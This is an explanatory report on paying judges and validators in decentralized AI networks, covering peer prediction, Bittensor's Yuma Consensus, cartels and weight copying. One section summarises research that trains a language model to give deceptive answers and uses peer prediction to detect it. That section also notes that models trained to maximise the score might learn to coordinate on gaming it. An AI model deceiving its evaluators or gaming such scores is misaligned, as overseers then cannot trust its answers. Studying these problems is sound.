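The subtraction in Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule works only if all the tasks are alike. Suppose half of a network's requests are math problems and half are stories. Two judges who call every math answer good and every story bad score 0.5 without assessing any answer's quality. The network can prevent this by comparing math answers only with other math answers. But it can't separate tasks by every feature judges might use, and each split leaves fewer tasks to compare.

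Correlated agreement requires knowing which pairs of answers tend to occur together. Shnayder and colleagues give a version that estimates this from the reports, but the number of tasks that guarantees a given accuracy grows with the cube of the number of possible answers. A scale of ten grades would need about 125 times as many tasks as a choice between two.

These rules also assume that judges care only about the payment for judging. Shnayder and colleagues exclude the case of a reviewer who misreports a restaurant's quality to bring it more business. A validator that also owns a contributor on the same subnet has such an interest, and outside payments can give any judge one.

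Rewards can be designed to account for such interests, at a price. *Sharing a Reward Based on Peer Evaluations* (Carvalho and Larson, 2010) considers a group whose members rate one another and divide a reward, much as participants did in the early version of Bittensor. If members rate one another directly, they lose nothing by lying, so even a small payment from a friend can buy a higher rating. In the paper's alternative, each member predicts how the group will rate every other member and earns a bonus for accuracy. If the bonus is large enough, no two members can gain by agreeing that one will overrate the other.

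For a group of n people, the bonus for predicting ratings must be so large that the ratings a member receives determine less than 1/n of the maximum reward. In a group of ten, less than 10% of the available pay would depend on the quality of the member's own work, and the rest would depend on predicting ratings. That may be acceptable for a committee, but a network that wants better model outputs would be spending most of its money on rating predictions.

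### Verifiers who rarely see a cheat

Inference checks have a right answer, but the network may have no trusted party to say which verifiers found it. *It Takes Two*, whose planted errors the previous section described, uses peer prediction, which pays verifiers according to how their reports compare. Each verifier reports that a piece of work is honest, is dishonest or contains a particular planted error, which Zhao and colleagues call a flag.

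Ordinary peer prediction fails here because cheating is so rare. If one piece of work in 1,000 is dishonest, honest verifiers with 90% accuracy would score 0.0013 under Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule. Payments based on the logarithmic measure of mutual information instead grow without limit as the cheating rate approaches zero. When two perfect verifiers both report a cheat, the reward is about 10 units if cheats occur once in 1,000 cases and 20 if they occur once in a million. The network also can't measure such small rates well.

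Planted errors give verifiers something to find at a rate the network controls. Zhao and colleagues then treat the design of the payments as a linear program, a standard kind of optimization problem. They look for a table of rewards that meets these conditions when the other verifiers are honest:

- A verifier who checks and reports honestly earns at least the cost of checking.
- A verifier who checks and reports something else earns nothing or loses money.
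- A verifier who doesn't check can't earn a positive amount on average.

The only information the network needs about the rate of real cheating is an upper limit. The second condition also excludes a strategy that many peer prediction rules allow. A judge who swaps "good" and "bad" in every report conveys as much information as an honest one, so if both judges swap, Dasgupta and Ghosh's rule pays them the full 0.2048. In a network that slashes contributors based on verifiers' reports, swapped reports would punish honest contributors and spare cheaters.

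Zhao and colleagues enlarge the gap between honest and dishonest pay so that the conditions still hold if some verifiers are malicious. They calculated payments for a system that verifies model training and found that the method could work with that system's typical settings. The guarantee still assumes that most verifiers are honest. It removes a single verifier's incentive to be lazy when the others are honest, but a large enough group could still coordinate on a false answer.

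### Letting a language model score written judgments

The rules so far all use short answers, but a useful review of a model's output may be several paragraphs long. Two reviewers almost never write the same sentence, so counting matches is useless. *Eliciting Informative Text Evaluations with Large Language Models* (Lu, Xu and colleagues, 2024) instead scores a review by how much it helps a language model predict another review. The model estimates the probability of the second review with and without having read the first, and the first reviewer earns more when the increase is larger.

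They tested this on Yelp reviews of restaurants and other businesses, and on reviews of papers submitted to ICLR, a machine learning conference. Scores fell when they removed information from a review. The average score also fell when they replaced a human review of a paper with one written by GPT-4, and it fell further with the older GPT-3.5.

A second version of the rule gives the predicting model the paper's abstract from the start, so a review earns nothing for repeating it. This version penalized the machine-written reviews more heavily. It partly addresses the problem of shared signals that take little effort to produce, because the network can subtract any signal it knows about. For example, a network could give the predictor a popular judge model's verdict and pay only for what a reviewer adds to it. But it can't subtract a private code it has never seen. The tests also replaced only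 one of the two reviews being compared. If both reviewers had submitted text from the same model, their reviews might have predicted each other very well.

Qiu, Carroll and Allen (2026), in *Truthfulness Despite Weak Supervision*, use the method to evaluate models. Several models answer the same question, and a separate model called the expert, which can be much smaller, tries to predict each answer with and without seeing another model's answer. In one of their examples, the expert gives Grace's answer a log-probability of −309.0 without seeing Eve's answer and −325.4 after seeing it. Eve's answer made the prediction worse, so Eve loses 16.4 points. The expert also sees how the models answered earlier questions, which makes it hard to gain from giving the same answer every time.

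The usual alternative to peer prediction is to have a model grade the answers directly. Qiu and colleagues compared how well the two methods identify dishonest models. Direct grading did worse than random guessing when the dishonest models were 5 to 20 times the judge's size. Peer prediction worked best when the size gap was large, including gaps of more than 100 to 1. It therefore suits an open network, where a validator with modest hardware may have to evaluate a much larger model.

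They also used the scores for training. They first trained a model with 8 billion parameters to give deceptive answers, then trained it to prefer high-scoring answers over low-scoring ones, using an expert with only 135 million parameters. In the most heavily corrupted version, accuracy had fallen from 50.8% to 34.2%, and the new training raised it to 43.2%, recovering a little over half of the loss.

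Qiu and colleagues prove that honest answers are an equilibrium and that no other equilibrium pays more, if all the models and experts share the same beliefs about how answers are related. They extend the result to models and experts with differing beliefs if the pool is large and varied. In the proof, however, a dishonest model can only alter its own answer by a fixed rule, so it can't coordinate with other models on a feature of the question, as the judges who counted characters did. Models owned by one operator could do this on purpose, and models trained to maximize the score might learn to do it on their own.

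## How Bittensor turns validators' scores into pay

Bittensor also has to pay validators without knowing the right scores. It uses a formula called Yuma Consensus, which the chain runs at the end of each cycle on the scores validators have submitted and the stake behind them. *Yuma Consensus*, the project's technical account of the formula, explains that a storage network can demand cryptographic proof that a supplier still holds a file, but judgments of model outputs differ even among honest validators, partly because each validator tests different work. A group that inflates its friends' scores can hide among those differences, which is the problem the formula is meant to solve.

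In a simple example, validators score two contributors, A and B. Honest validators hold 60% of the stake and give the contributors the scores they deserve, 0.8 for A and 0.2 for B. A cartel holds the other 40% and owns B, so its validators score A at 0 and B at 1.

### From scores to contributors' pay

A validator needs a permit to score contributors, and the subnet owner always has one, according to *For agents*, Bittensor's documentation file for software agents. The chain scales each validator's scores to add up to 1, so each score is the share of pay the validator proposes for that contributor. The owner can require validators to score a minimum number of contributors, but the setting for the maximum share per contributor currently imposes no limit, so a validator can give nearly everything to a favorite.

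If the chain weighted the proposals by stake and averaged them, A would get 0.6 × 0.8 = 48% of the contributors' pay. B would get 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 1 = 52%, despite doing only a fifth of the useful work.

Yuma Consensus prevents this by setting a ceiling on each contributor's score. Let S(i) be validator i's share of the stake and W(i, j) its score for contributor j. The ceiling M(j) is the highest score that enough validators support, meaning that validators with at least a share κ of the stake scored j that high or higher. κ is normally one half, which makes the ceiling a stake-weighted median. The chain then lowers, or clips, every score above the ceiling:

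C(i, j) = min(W(i, j), M(j))

All validators scored B at 0.2 or higher, but only the cartel's 40% scored it above 0.2. B's ceiling is therefore 0.2, and the cartel's score of 1 for B is cut to 0.2. A's ceiling is 0.8, so the cartel's score for A stays at 0.

Next, the chain adds up each contributor's clipped scores, weighted by stake, and divides the contributors' pay in proportion to the totals:

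R(j) = sum over all validators i of S(i) × C(i, j)

I(j) = R(j) / (sum of R over all contributors)

A's total is 0.6 × 0.8 = 0.48, and B's is 0.6 × 0.2 + 0.4 × 0.2 = 0.20. A therefore gets 0.48/0.68, or 71%, of the pay, and B gets 29%.

B still gets more than the 20% it deserves, because the chain lowers scores that are too high but doesn't raise those that are too low. The cartel's zero also lowers A's share of the pay by about nine percentage points. Bittensor correctly points out that a minority can't reduce an honest contributor's consensus score, but that score is only a ceiling, and A's pay also depends on the scores below it.

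### How validators earn their share

Each contributor's performance also determines part of the validators' pay. If A earns 71% of the contributors' pay, the chain assigns 71% of the validators' pay to those who backed A. Bittensor calls a validator's claim on the portion attached to one contributor a bond, though it doesn't lock up any tokens.

The size of a bond depends on the validator's stake and score. A setting called the bond penalty, β, determines how much of a score above the ceiling counts:

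V(i, j) = (1 − β) × W(i, j) + β × C(i, j)

New bond(i, j) = S(i) × V(i, j) / (sum of S(k) × V(k, j) over all validators k)

Validators receive bonds for their original scores at β = 0, and only for their clipped scores at β = 1, the default. Bittensor's *bonds_penalty* gives the example of a validator who scores a contributor at 0.70 when the ceiling is 0.10. If β = 1, the validator earns no bond for the excess 0.60 of its total score of 1.

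In the two-contributor example, only the honest validators scored A above zero, so they hold the whole bond with A. For B, stake times score is 0.12 for the honest validators and 0.08 for the cartel, so they hold 60% and 40% of the bond.

The chain phases in changes through a moving average that typically takes 10% of the new bond and 90% of the old one:

B(i, j) = 0.1 × new bond(i, j) + 0.9 × previous B(i, j)

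With 72-minute cycles, a bond moves halfway to its new level in about eight hours. According to Bittensor, this delay prevents sudden changes that validators could exploit and rewards those who discover a good contributor early, since latecomers need time to build up their bonds.

The default bond penalty largely cancels the second benefit. If validators with more than half the stake still score a newcomer at zero, the newcomer's ceiling is zero, so an early backer builds no bond. Bittensor acknowledges that a full penalty may be undesirable for validators who explore, or who have too little stake to get contributors' attention and can test only some of them.

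A validator's share of the validators' pay is the sum of its bonds, each multiplied by that contributor's share of the contributors' pay:

D(i) = sum over all contributors j of B(i, j) × I(j)

Once the bonds have settled, the honest validators earn all of the 71% attached to A and 60% of the 29% attached to B, or 88% in total. The cartel earns the remaining 12%. By default, contributors and validators receive equal amounts, so the honest side, including A, receives about 79% of their combined earnings.

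| Case | B's share of contributors' pay | Cartel's share of validators' pay | Cartel's share of both |
|---|---|---|---|
| 40% cartel scores honestly | 20% | 40% | 30% |
| 40% cartel lies, no clipping | 52% | 40% | 46% |
| 40% cartel lies, clipping, β = 0 | 29% | 23% | 26% |
| 40% cartel lies, clipping, β = 1 | 29% | 12% | 21% |
| 60% cartel lies, clipping, β = 1 | 100% | 88% | 94% |

Lying raises the cartel's share of total income from 30% to 46% without clipping, but lowers it to 21% with clipping and the full bond penalty. In the second case, B earns more than it would under honest scoring, but the cartel's validators lose more than B gains because they have given up their bond with A.

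This deterrent depends on the honest validators agreeing. Suppose one of them, with 10% of all stake, sincerely scores A at 0.6 and B at 0.4. It and the cartel together have the half of all stake needed to raise B's ceiling to 0.4. B then gets 39% of the contributors' pay, and the cartel takes about 30% overall, almost exactly what it would earn by scoring honestly.

If the cartel holds 60% of the stake, the same formulas favor it. Validators with most of the stake score A at zero, so A's ceiling is zero and A earns nothing. The honest validators hold 40% of the stake but get only 12% of the validators' pay, the same share the cartel received when it was in the minority.

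Subnet owners can also choose Yuma3, a newer variant described in Bittensor's *yuma3_enabled*. It sets contributors' pay in the same way but multiplies by the validator's stake at the end of the bond calculation instead of the beginning. According to Learn Bittensor, a guide to the network, this fixes a disadvantage for validators with little stake. A further option, Liquid Alpha, lets each bond change at its own speed. The developers intended this partly to discourage validators from copying one another. Yuma3 and the older variant can divide the same pay differently when validators disagree, but the bond penalty applies in both.

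### What the project's simulations found

Bittensor's developers tested the formulas on simulated networks of 512 participants, 64 of them validators, to see whether an honest majority would keep its share of the stake if every token paid out became new stake for the side that earned it. To do so, the majority must receive at least as large a share of the new tokens as it holds of the stake. Whether it does depends on what the documentation calls honest utility, the share of the useful work that honest contributors do.

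The simulated honest validators gave correct scores on average, with random variation. All dishonest participants belonged to a single cartel, which could freely give itself any score. The results below show how much of the useful work the honest side had to do to keep 60% of the stake.

| What the developers varied | Values tested | Honest utility needed |
|---|---|---|
| Typical variation in scores, relative to the average score | 0%, 20%, 40% | 60%, 67%, 73% |
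| Bond penalty | 0, 0.5, 1 | 78%, 76%, 73% |
| Validators' part of the pay they share with contributors | 0%, 25%, 50% | 82%, 78%, 73% |

The first figure, 60%, would be the same if everyone scored honestly. A side with 60% of the stake would then get 60% of the validators' pay and a share of the contributors' pay equal to its share of the useful work, so it would need to do 60% of the work to keep its share of the stake. By the formulas, when honest validators agree exactly, a cartel with 40% of the stake can't do better at that level than by scoring honestly. The additional 7 and 13 percentage points are what the cartel gains by hiding its scoring among honest validators' disagreements.

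Bittensor reports that variation in scores on the real network is typically 20% to 40%. It compares Bitcoin's 51% attack with what it calls a "40% stake + 30% utility attack" on Yuma Consensus. Where scores vary widely, a cartel that starts with 40% of the stake could gain a majority over time, but it would have to do about 30% of the useful work honestly.

The validators' share of the pay matters because only validators lose anything by scoring an honest contributor too low. If all the pay went to contributors, the cartel could give A a score of zero without losing any pay. The honest side would then need to do 71% of the work to keep 60% of the stake, even if all honest scores agreed exactly. The developers' figure, which allows for variation in those scores, is 82%.

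Under the limits in force since October 2026, an owner could give 20% of the subnet's emission to validators and 60% to contributors, which is the 25% case in the table. Contributors would earn more, but the subnet would have less protection against a cartel.

The developers also tested values of κ other than one half. A group with a share κ of the stake can raise its own contributors' ceilings as high as it likes, and a group with more than 1 − κ can hold other contributors' ceilings at zero. At κ = 0.4, the 40% cartel in the example would escape clipping. At κ = 0.6, any group with more than 40% of the stake could deprive honest contributors of all their pay. Setting κ to one half maximizes the stake needed for whichever attack is easier.

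Anyone can repeat these simulations, because the code is in the chain's public test suite and takes about 25 minutes to build and run. But Bittensor's statement that the formula "guarantees long-term network honesty" depends on several assumptions in the model.

The model's most important assumption is that an honest majority exists. In the model, participants can gain stake only by earning it. On the real network, anyone can also buy tokens or persuade delegators to move theirs, and contributors can sell what they earn instead of staking it.

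The simulated validators' errors are also independent, whereas real validators may share the mistakes of a common judge model. Their scores would then all be wrong but vary little, and low variation counts as a favorable condition in the simulation.

The simulation covers a single cycle and leaves out the moving average. The developers argue that if the honest side keeps its share in one cycle, it will also keep it over many. That is reasonable if behavior stays the same, but the simulation doesn't test a cartel that changes its scores from cycle to cycle to exploit how slowly bonds move.

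### What the documentation means by slashing

Bittensor's documentation says the formula penalizes selfish validators by "slashing their voting stake (bonds) and validation rewards". The formulas reduce a validator's bonds, its new pay and the influence of its scores, but they take no tokens from the validator or its delegators, as real slashing would.

Suppose the 40% cartel keeps lying until the network has issued new tokens equal to a tenth of all existing stake, and everyone stakes what they receive. The cartel gets 21% of the new tokens, so its share of the stake falls only from 40% to 38%. If the network instead slashed a fifth of the cartel's tokens, that share would fall to 35% at once.

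The cartel's validators can also recover quickly. If they start scoring with the majority, they regain half of their lost bonds in about eight hours. Their penalty is the reward they forfeit, which depends on how long they keep lying. Validators who lose their permits lose all their bonds and have to rebuild them when they return, but this penalizes them for having too little stake, not for scoring inaccurately.

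### Paying validators to match the majority

With the full bond penalty, the formulas for validators' pay can be combined into a simpler one. If the scores stay the same long enough for the bonds to settle, the classic version pays validator i a share of

D(i) = S(i) × T(i) / (sum of S(k) × T(k) over all validators k)

T(i), which Bittensor calls validator trust, is the sum of the validator's clipped scores. In the example, the honest validators keep their full score of 1, and the cartel keeps 0.2. Multiplying their stakes by these sums gives 0.60 and 0.08, which are again 88% and 12% of the total.

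The formula doesn't include true quality. A validator does best when none of its scores exceeds the ceiling, which comes from other validators' scores. Yuma Consensus therefore pays validators for agreement, as output agreement does, but with a stake-weighted majority in place of a single partner.

Suppose A quietly switches to a cheaper model and now deserves 0.2, while B deserves 0.8. Validators with 30% of the stake notice and change their scores, but the other 70% keep submitting the old ones. B's ceiling remains 0.2, so the scores from the validators who noticed count as 0.2 for A and 0.2 for B, a total of 0.4 instead of 1. Their share of the validators' pay falls from 30% to about 15%, and they also paid for the checks. A still earns 76% of the contributors' pay.

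The chain can't distinguish this group from a cartel because the rule, which Bittensor describes as anonymous, uses only the scores and the stake behind them, with no information about who is honest. A minority that promotes its own contributor and a minority that has found a real change in quality both lose pay for disagreeing. The second group benefits only if validators with at least half of the stake come to agree with it.

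Validators share a fixed amount of tokens, so as a group they don't earn more by agreeing. But the rule has an uninformative equilibrium, in which they all submit the usual scores without testing anything and each earns in proportion to its stake. The only restraint is that bad outputs may eventually lower the price of the subnet's token. A validator can also avoid both testing and disagreement by copying the majority's scores.

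### Null Consensus

Bittensor plans to let subnet owners choose Null Consensus instead of Yuma Consensus, which would remain the default. Under Null Consensus, one validator's scores determine all contributors' pay. In November 2026, Bittensor's *Network upgrades, in order* still listed it as upcoming, and Bittensor had published checks to run on a test network before approving it for the main one.

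Each cycle, the chain would select the validator with the most stake weight on the subnet, and only that validator could submit scores. The chain would not calculate ceilings or bonds. It would divide the validators' pay among everyone with stake on the subnet in proportion to that stake. Validators who were inactive or had no permit would also be paid.

This would make large subnets practical. Yuma Consensus has to maintain a bond for every validator-contributor pair, while the work of calculating pay under Null grows only in proportion to the number of participants. The current limit is 256 participants. Bittensor's guide gives the new limit as 2,500, but its upgrade list gives 16,000.

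Null Consensus would remove the protection of requiring half of the stake to support a score. Suppose the 40% cartel in the example puts all of its stake behind one validator, while six honest validators have 10% each. The chain would select the cartel's validator, which could give B all of the contributors' pay. The cartel would also receive 40% of the validators' pay, bringing its share of the total to 70%, compared with 21% under Yuma Consensus. If one honest validator held the whole 60%, the cartel's share would be 30%.

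The selected validator would also have no direct financial reason to be accurate, since its pay would depend only on its stake. It could save money by not testing and still receive the same pay. According to Bittensor, if it submitted an empty list, the chain would divide the contributors' pay equally among all registered participants, including those that had done no work.

Delegators could respond by moving their stake to another validator, which the chain would select once it had the most stake. But they would first have to notice the bad scoring, and their share of the validators' pay wouldn't fall as a result of it. Under Yuma Consensus, a validator who disagrees with the majority earns less, so its delegators have at least that signal, although they can't tell from it which side is right.

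## Validators who copy other validators' scores

Yuma Consensus pays validators for agreeing with the majority, and Bittensor originally made every validator's scores public as soon as they reached the chain. A validator could therefore read the other scores, work out the consensus and submit it without testing anything. This is called weight copying because Bittensor calls the scores "weights".

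### Why a copy can earn more than the original

Suppose three honest validators with equal stake test contributors A and B. One scores them at 0.75 and 0.25, another at 0.80 and 0.20, and the third at 0.85 and 0.15. Clipping caps each score at the median, which is 0.80 for A and 0.20 for B, so the three validators' scores add up to 0.95, 1 and 0.95. A small copier who submits 0.80 and 0.20 keeps the full 1. It earns about 5% more per staked token than two of the three honest validators, and it has no testing costs.

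*Weight Copying in Bittensor*, a May 2024 working paper from the Opentensor Foundation, which develops Bittensor, proves that when everyone else's scores are fixed and the full bond penalty applies, no other submission pays a validator more in that cycle than the consensus scores. As a validator raises its score for a contributor, its share of the bond with that contributor grows, and so does its pay, until the score reaches the ceiling. Under the penalty, anything above the ceiling earns nothing. A validator's scores must add up to 1, so exceeding one ceiling leaves it short of another. The consensus scores avoid this waste. The proof assumes that the validator's scores don't affect contributors' pay, which is reasonable for a small validator but not for one with much of the stake.

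According to Learn Bittensor's *The Weight Copying Problem*, many large copiers calculated the stake-weighted median this way and earned more per token than any honest validator.

New validators had another reason to copy. Taostats' *Weight Copying* explains that contributors on some subnets ignored requests from validators with little stake, so a newcomer couldn't test them properly. Copying let the newcomer show good returns and attract the delegators it needed.

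### How much copying paid, and how common it was

The best available comparison of yields comes from Taostats, which publishes data on Bittensor and also runs a validator. Since September 2024, validators have been able to assign their stake on a subnet to another validator, who does the scoring for a fee. In *Are parent hotkeys the new Weight copying?*, Taostats estimated what a validator would earn by assigning its stake to each of ten others. Taostats' own validator would return 0.413 TAO a day per 1,000 TAO staked, and three others would return 5% to 17% more. Taostats counted five of the ten as non-copiers and wrote that copying would always pay better. Some of the difference may come from fees, and Taostats competes with the validators it marked as copiers. But it also reports that many copiers tried assigning some of their stake, earned less and went back to copying.

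There seems to be no published estimate of the copiers' total stake. In October 2024, *Weight Copiers Begone*, in the newsletter TAO Times, reported a public dispute over one company's alleged copying. The company's validator was the network's third largest when the company sold it two months later, according to the newsletter's *Huge Validator Acquisition*. The newsletter doesn't establish whether the accusation was true.

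### Hiding scores until they are old

Opentensor's remedy was commit-reveal, which keeps scores secret until it is too late to copy them. In the original design, each validator went through four steps per round:

1. It tested the contributors and decided on its scores.
2. Before a deadline, it published a hash of the scores combined with a random number.
3. After the deadline, it published the scores and the random number.
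4. The chain recalculated the hash and accepted the scores if it matched. If the validator revealed nothing valid, its previous scores stayed in force.

The hash stops a validator from changing its scores after seeing other validators' scores. Without the random number, a validator who submitted the same scores twice would publish the same hash twice, and a copier could recognize the repeated scores.

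When validators had to reveal scores by hand, one could wait for the others to reveal, then decide whether its new scores or its old ones were closer to the consensus. Learn Bittensor's *Commit Reveal* describes how the current version closes this loophole. The validator's software encrypts the scores so that they can be unlocked only with a value that drand, an independent network, publishes at a set time. Until then, nobody can decrypt the scores, not even the validator that submitted them. Afterwards the chain decrypts them automatically and uses them to calculate pay. TAO Times' *Cheaters Begone!* reported the launch of encrypted scores on the main network in December 2024.

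Subnet owners can keep validators' scores encrypted for 1 to 100 cycles, or 72 minutes to five days. Bittensor's *commit_reveal_period* defaults to one cycle. Encryption doesn't stop validators from sharing scores privately before they submit them, so two validators with the same owner can still use one evaluation.

Hiding scores also delays contributors' pay and feedback. A new contributor is protected from removal for a limited time. If scores stay hidden for longer than that, the contributor can be removed before any of its work counts. On two of the subnets that Opentensor studied in 2024, deterring copiers would have required hiding scores for 6,840 blocks, but new contributors were protected for only 5,000. Opentensor advised subnet owners to extend the protection along with the delay.

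### Why stale scores can still be accurate

Commit-reveal makes a copier submit old scores. This costs the copier money only if contributors' relative quality has changed in the meantime.

Opentensor's proof shows that commit-reveal can deter copying in at least one situation, where quality changes constantly. In each round, a coin toss decides which of two sets of scores all the honest validators submit. The copier sees only the last round's scores, so it is wrong half the time. If being wrong costs it more than an amount ε, copying loses more than ε/2 per round on average, and honest work pays better as long as testing costs less than ε/2. (The formal condition compares the best possible pay under the two sets of scores, which doesn't guarantee that being wrong costs ε.) The proof covers pay in a single round, and Opentensor left the effect over many rounds as an open problem.

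The result changes greatly when quality is more stable. Suppose A deserves 0.8 and B 0.2, and they occasionally swap places. An outdated copy counts for 0.2 + 0.2 = 0.4 instead of 1, so the copier loses 60% of its pay while its scores are wrong. The table shows the copier's average loss, ignoring the slow adjustment of bonds.

| Chance of a swap per cycle | Hidden for 1 cycle | 5 cycles | 19 cycles |
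|---|---|---|---|
| 50% (a coin toss) | 30% | 30% | 30% |
| 10% | 6% | 20% | 30% |
| 2% | 1.2% | 5.5% | 16% |
| 0.2% | 0.1% | 0.6% | 2.2% |

Learn Bittensor acknowledges that if rankings hardly change, "nothing can prevent weight copying". It advises owners to design tasks that demand continuous improvement, so that old scores soon become inaccurate. That may suit a competition to train better models, but in an inference subnet whose contributors should all run the same model reliably, there is little reason for rankings to change every few hours.

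### How large the loss must be

The loss needed to stop copying depends on the commission that validators charge delegators, which was 18% by default. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* divides the copier's pay per token by the median validator's and distinguishes three ranges of this ratio.

| Copier's relative pay | Delegators who pay the same commission | An operator who won't test contributors |
|---|---|---|
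| Above 1 | earn more with the copier | should copy |
| Above 0.82, up to 1 | do no better with the copier | should still copy with its own stake |
| 0.82 or less | earn more with the median validator | should delegate its stake instead |

In the middle range, an operator might earn 95 TAO by copying, 82 by delegating to an honest validator after an 18 TAO commission, or 100 minus the cost of testing by scoring honestly. Copying is therefore the best choice if testing costs more than 5 TAO. Copying is more likely to be the best choice for a small validator, because testing costs about the same regardless of stake.

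A copier in this range may not lose its delegators either. With relative pay of 0.95, it could charge any commission below about 13.7% and still offer them more than an honest validator that charges 18%. It can afford the lower commission because it has no testing costs.

To see which range applied in practice, Opentensor replayed about two days of real scores from 30 subnets in May 2024. On each subnet, it added an artificial validator that held 5% of the stake and always submitted the latest consensus it could see. Hiding the scores for long enough brought the copier's pay below the median on 20 subnets. Five needed one cycle and the other 15 needed between 3 and 19. On the other ten subnets, the copier's pay never fell below the median, even when scores were 19 cycles old. Its relative pay didn't drop to 0.82 on any subnet, so Opentensor expected copying to continue.

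The effect was also small. *Solving the Free-Rider Problem in Bittensor*, a poster by Liu, Yu and Steeves based on the same data, reported that hiding scores reduced the copier's relative pay by 0% to 11%, depending on the subnet. Even this may overstate how well hiding works. The scores were public when the data was collected, so the median validator may itself have been a copier, with fresher information than the artificial copier had.

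### Making bonds move faster

Bonds that adjust slowly limit a copier's losses. At the typical rate of 10% per cycle, a copier with outdated scores loses only a tenth of the affected bond in the first cycle. In July 2024, Opentensor proposed to change this with Liquid Alpha, which it described in *Amplifying the Weight-copying Penalty in Bittensor* (2024). In that version, how quickly bonds with a contributor adjust depends on the contributor's consensus score.

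Opentensor tested Liquid Alpha in a simulation with three validators and four contributors. Two validators scored accurately and held 99% of the stake. The third, a copier, held the other 1% and submitted scores that were five cycles old. When one contributor's score jumped from 0 to 0.5, Liquid Alpha cut the copier's share of the validators' pay in the fifth cycle from 0.71% to 0.53%. This is a 25% reduction, though Opentensor reported it as 33%. After a jump of 0.1, the reduction was 6%, and from the eighth cycle on, Liquid Alpha helped the copier.

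The reversal follows from how moving averages work. Faster bonds fall further while the copier's scores are out of date, but they also recover sooner. If the contributor's pay stays at its new level, these effects cancel out, and the copier loses about the same total at any fixed speed. Faster bonds increase the total loss mainly when the contributor's pay drops again before slower bonds would have recovered. Liquid Alpha therefore has the same weakness as commit-reveal: both work best where quality changes often.

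On real data from three days in May 2024, Liquid Alpha reduced how long scores had to stay hidden for copiers to earn less than honest validators. The time fell by 2 to 8 cycles on eight subnets, but 3 to 11 cycles were still needed. The formula had no effect on subnets where the scores at the 25th and 75th percentiles were equal, as happens when most contributors score zero.

The results also show that it is hard for an owner to choose the right delay. Without Liquid Alpha, subnet 19 needed 9 cycles in the two-day sample and 15 in the three-day sample. On subnet 13, no delay of up to 19 cycles worked in the shorter sample, but 5 cycles were enough in the longer one. Liu, Yu and Steeves acknowledged that both defenses required users to experiment a lot.

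Bittensor has since redesigned Liquid Alpha, so the 2024 simulations are a poor guide to the current version. Bittensor's *liquid_alpha_enabled* describes a version in which bonds adjust at a separate rate for each pair of validator and contributor. The rate rises as the validator's score or bond gets further from the reference value. With the default settings, bonds move between 70% and 90% of the way to their new level each cycle, compared with 10% when Liquid Alpha is off. Most of that increase comes from turning Liquid Alpha on, because a difference of 0.1 from the reference value raises the rate only from 70.1% to about 70.4%.

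An upgrade in August 2026 let owners choose whether Liquid Alpha compares scores with the current or the previous cycle's consensus. It uses the previous cycle's by default when the bond penalty is at its maximum, according to Bittensor's *The V446 Upgrade* (2026). This is presumably because the full penalty already lowers any score above the current consensus to match it, so no score could exceed it.

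Liquid Alpha now works only on subnets that use Yuma3, the newer formula, which also fixed a fault that let validators collect pay for old evaluations. Learn Bittensor's *How Yuma Consensus 3 Makes Bittensor More Fair* explains that bonds with a contributor used to change only while validators with at least half the stake were scoring it. If they stopped, the old bonds could stay frozen for months. If the contributor then became important again, the holders of those bonds collected most of the reward, while the validators testing it received very little.

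Learn Bittensor recommends Liquid Alpha for getting copiers removed from subnets whose scores change only about once a week, but it gives no figures. With the default hiding time, a copier on such a subnet would have outdated scores for 72 minutes a week, less than 1% of the time. The copier might lose its place if its pay dropped sharply at the wrong moment, but the lost income would be trivial.

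### Who counts as a copier

A network could try to identify copiers and penalize them directly, but the evidence is ambiguous. *Weight Copying in Bittensor* defines a copy as a series of scores that stays within a set distance of another validator's earlier scores. Under this definition, two validators can each count as copying the other. If the scores of validators A and B both rise and fall repeatedly, B's may follow A's by an hour, while A's resemble those B submitted a day earlier. A dishonest validator could also briefly submit a wide range of scores and then accuse everyone who later used similar ones.

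Honest validators can also submit matching scores. They may run the same scoring code on contributors whose quality is stable, and an honest validator with a slow connection may always submit last. The scores don't show whether a validator did any testing, so a rule that slashed validators for matching would punish accurate work, especially on the subnets with stable rankings where commit-reveal is weakest.

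People have relied on suspicion and public pressure to discourage copying. Taostats shows the returns of suspected copiers in red, and some subnets have blocked copiers' access to data. Shortly before encrypted scores launched, Mentat Minds objected that an open network shouldn't depend on anyone's opinion of who is honest. It argued that Bittensor should make copying unprofitable instead of shaming copiers.

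*BIT-0002* (2024), a draft proposal from Inference Labs, which develops cryptographic proofs for AI, proposes that validators prove they ran the subnet's scoring code. Each validator would submit a zero-knowledge proof with its scores, and a subnet owner could set the weight of any scores without a proof to zero. The proof would include the validator's identity, so nobody else could reuse it. Inference Labs estimated that checking proofs from 20 validators on each of 64 subnets would take about ten minutes of computing per cycle.

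The proof would show that the scores followed from certain inputs, but Inference Labs acknowledges that a validator could predict the consensus and make up inputs that lead to it. Its proposal therefore combines the proofs with forms of commit-reveal that give contributors some feedback immediately, such as a rough rank, while the exact scores stay hidden.

### Whether copying has declined

TrustedStake, a company that chooses validators for its customers' tokens and promises to avoid copiers, has made the clearest claim of success. According to The Tao Daily's *TrustedStake Pledges to Fight Weight Copying*, the company said in August 2025 that the difference in yield between copiers and other validators was "now negligible". It credited its own software, commit-reveal and Yuma3, but the report included no data. Even equal yields wouldn't show that copying had stopped, because a copier who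 earns as much as an honest validator still saves the cost of testing.

Commit-reveal is now on by default for new subnets, according to Bittensor's *commit_reveal_weights_enabled*, though owners can turn it off. But in March 2026, a collaborator on Bittensor's code wrote that some subnets still could not use it, in a comment on the Inference Labs proposal (HudsonGraeme, *BIT-XXXX*, 2024). The developers planned a more flexible version in which a future block or a condition in an on-chain program would trigger decryption.

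Copying has probably become less profitable where scores are hidden and rankings change quickly. Without a comparison of validators' behavior before and after these changes, it is unclear how much copying remains.

### Several stakes, one evaluation

Copying wastes money that the network pays for checking. If copiers hold 60% of a subnet's stake and submit the consensus scores, they and their delegators receive about 60% of the validators' pay without doing any testing. The validators who still test have less income to cover their costs, which gives them a reason to copy too.

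Copying can also stop scores from responding to evidence. If the 60% all resubmit the last consensus, the ceilings can't move, because most of the stake still supports the old scores. Validators who notice a change then earn less per token than those who don't, as in the earlier example of a contributor who switches to a cheaper model.

If the copiers follow only the validators who still test, the scores can change, but fewer people control them. Those validators hold 40% of the stake, so a group with just over 20% can determine the median that everyone else copies. Yuma Consensus normally protects against any cartel with less than half of the stake, but this much smaller group could defeat it. Mentat Minds similarly argues that a single validator with unusual scores can sway the consensus more easily when others are copying.

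Openly assigning stake to another validator, like copying its scores, puts several stakes behind one evaluation. But when stake is assigned openly, the validator who does the work receives a fee (4.5% for Taostats), and anyone can see that the stakes share one evaluation.

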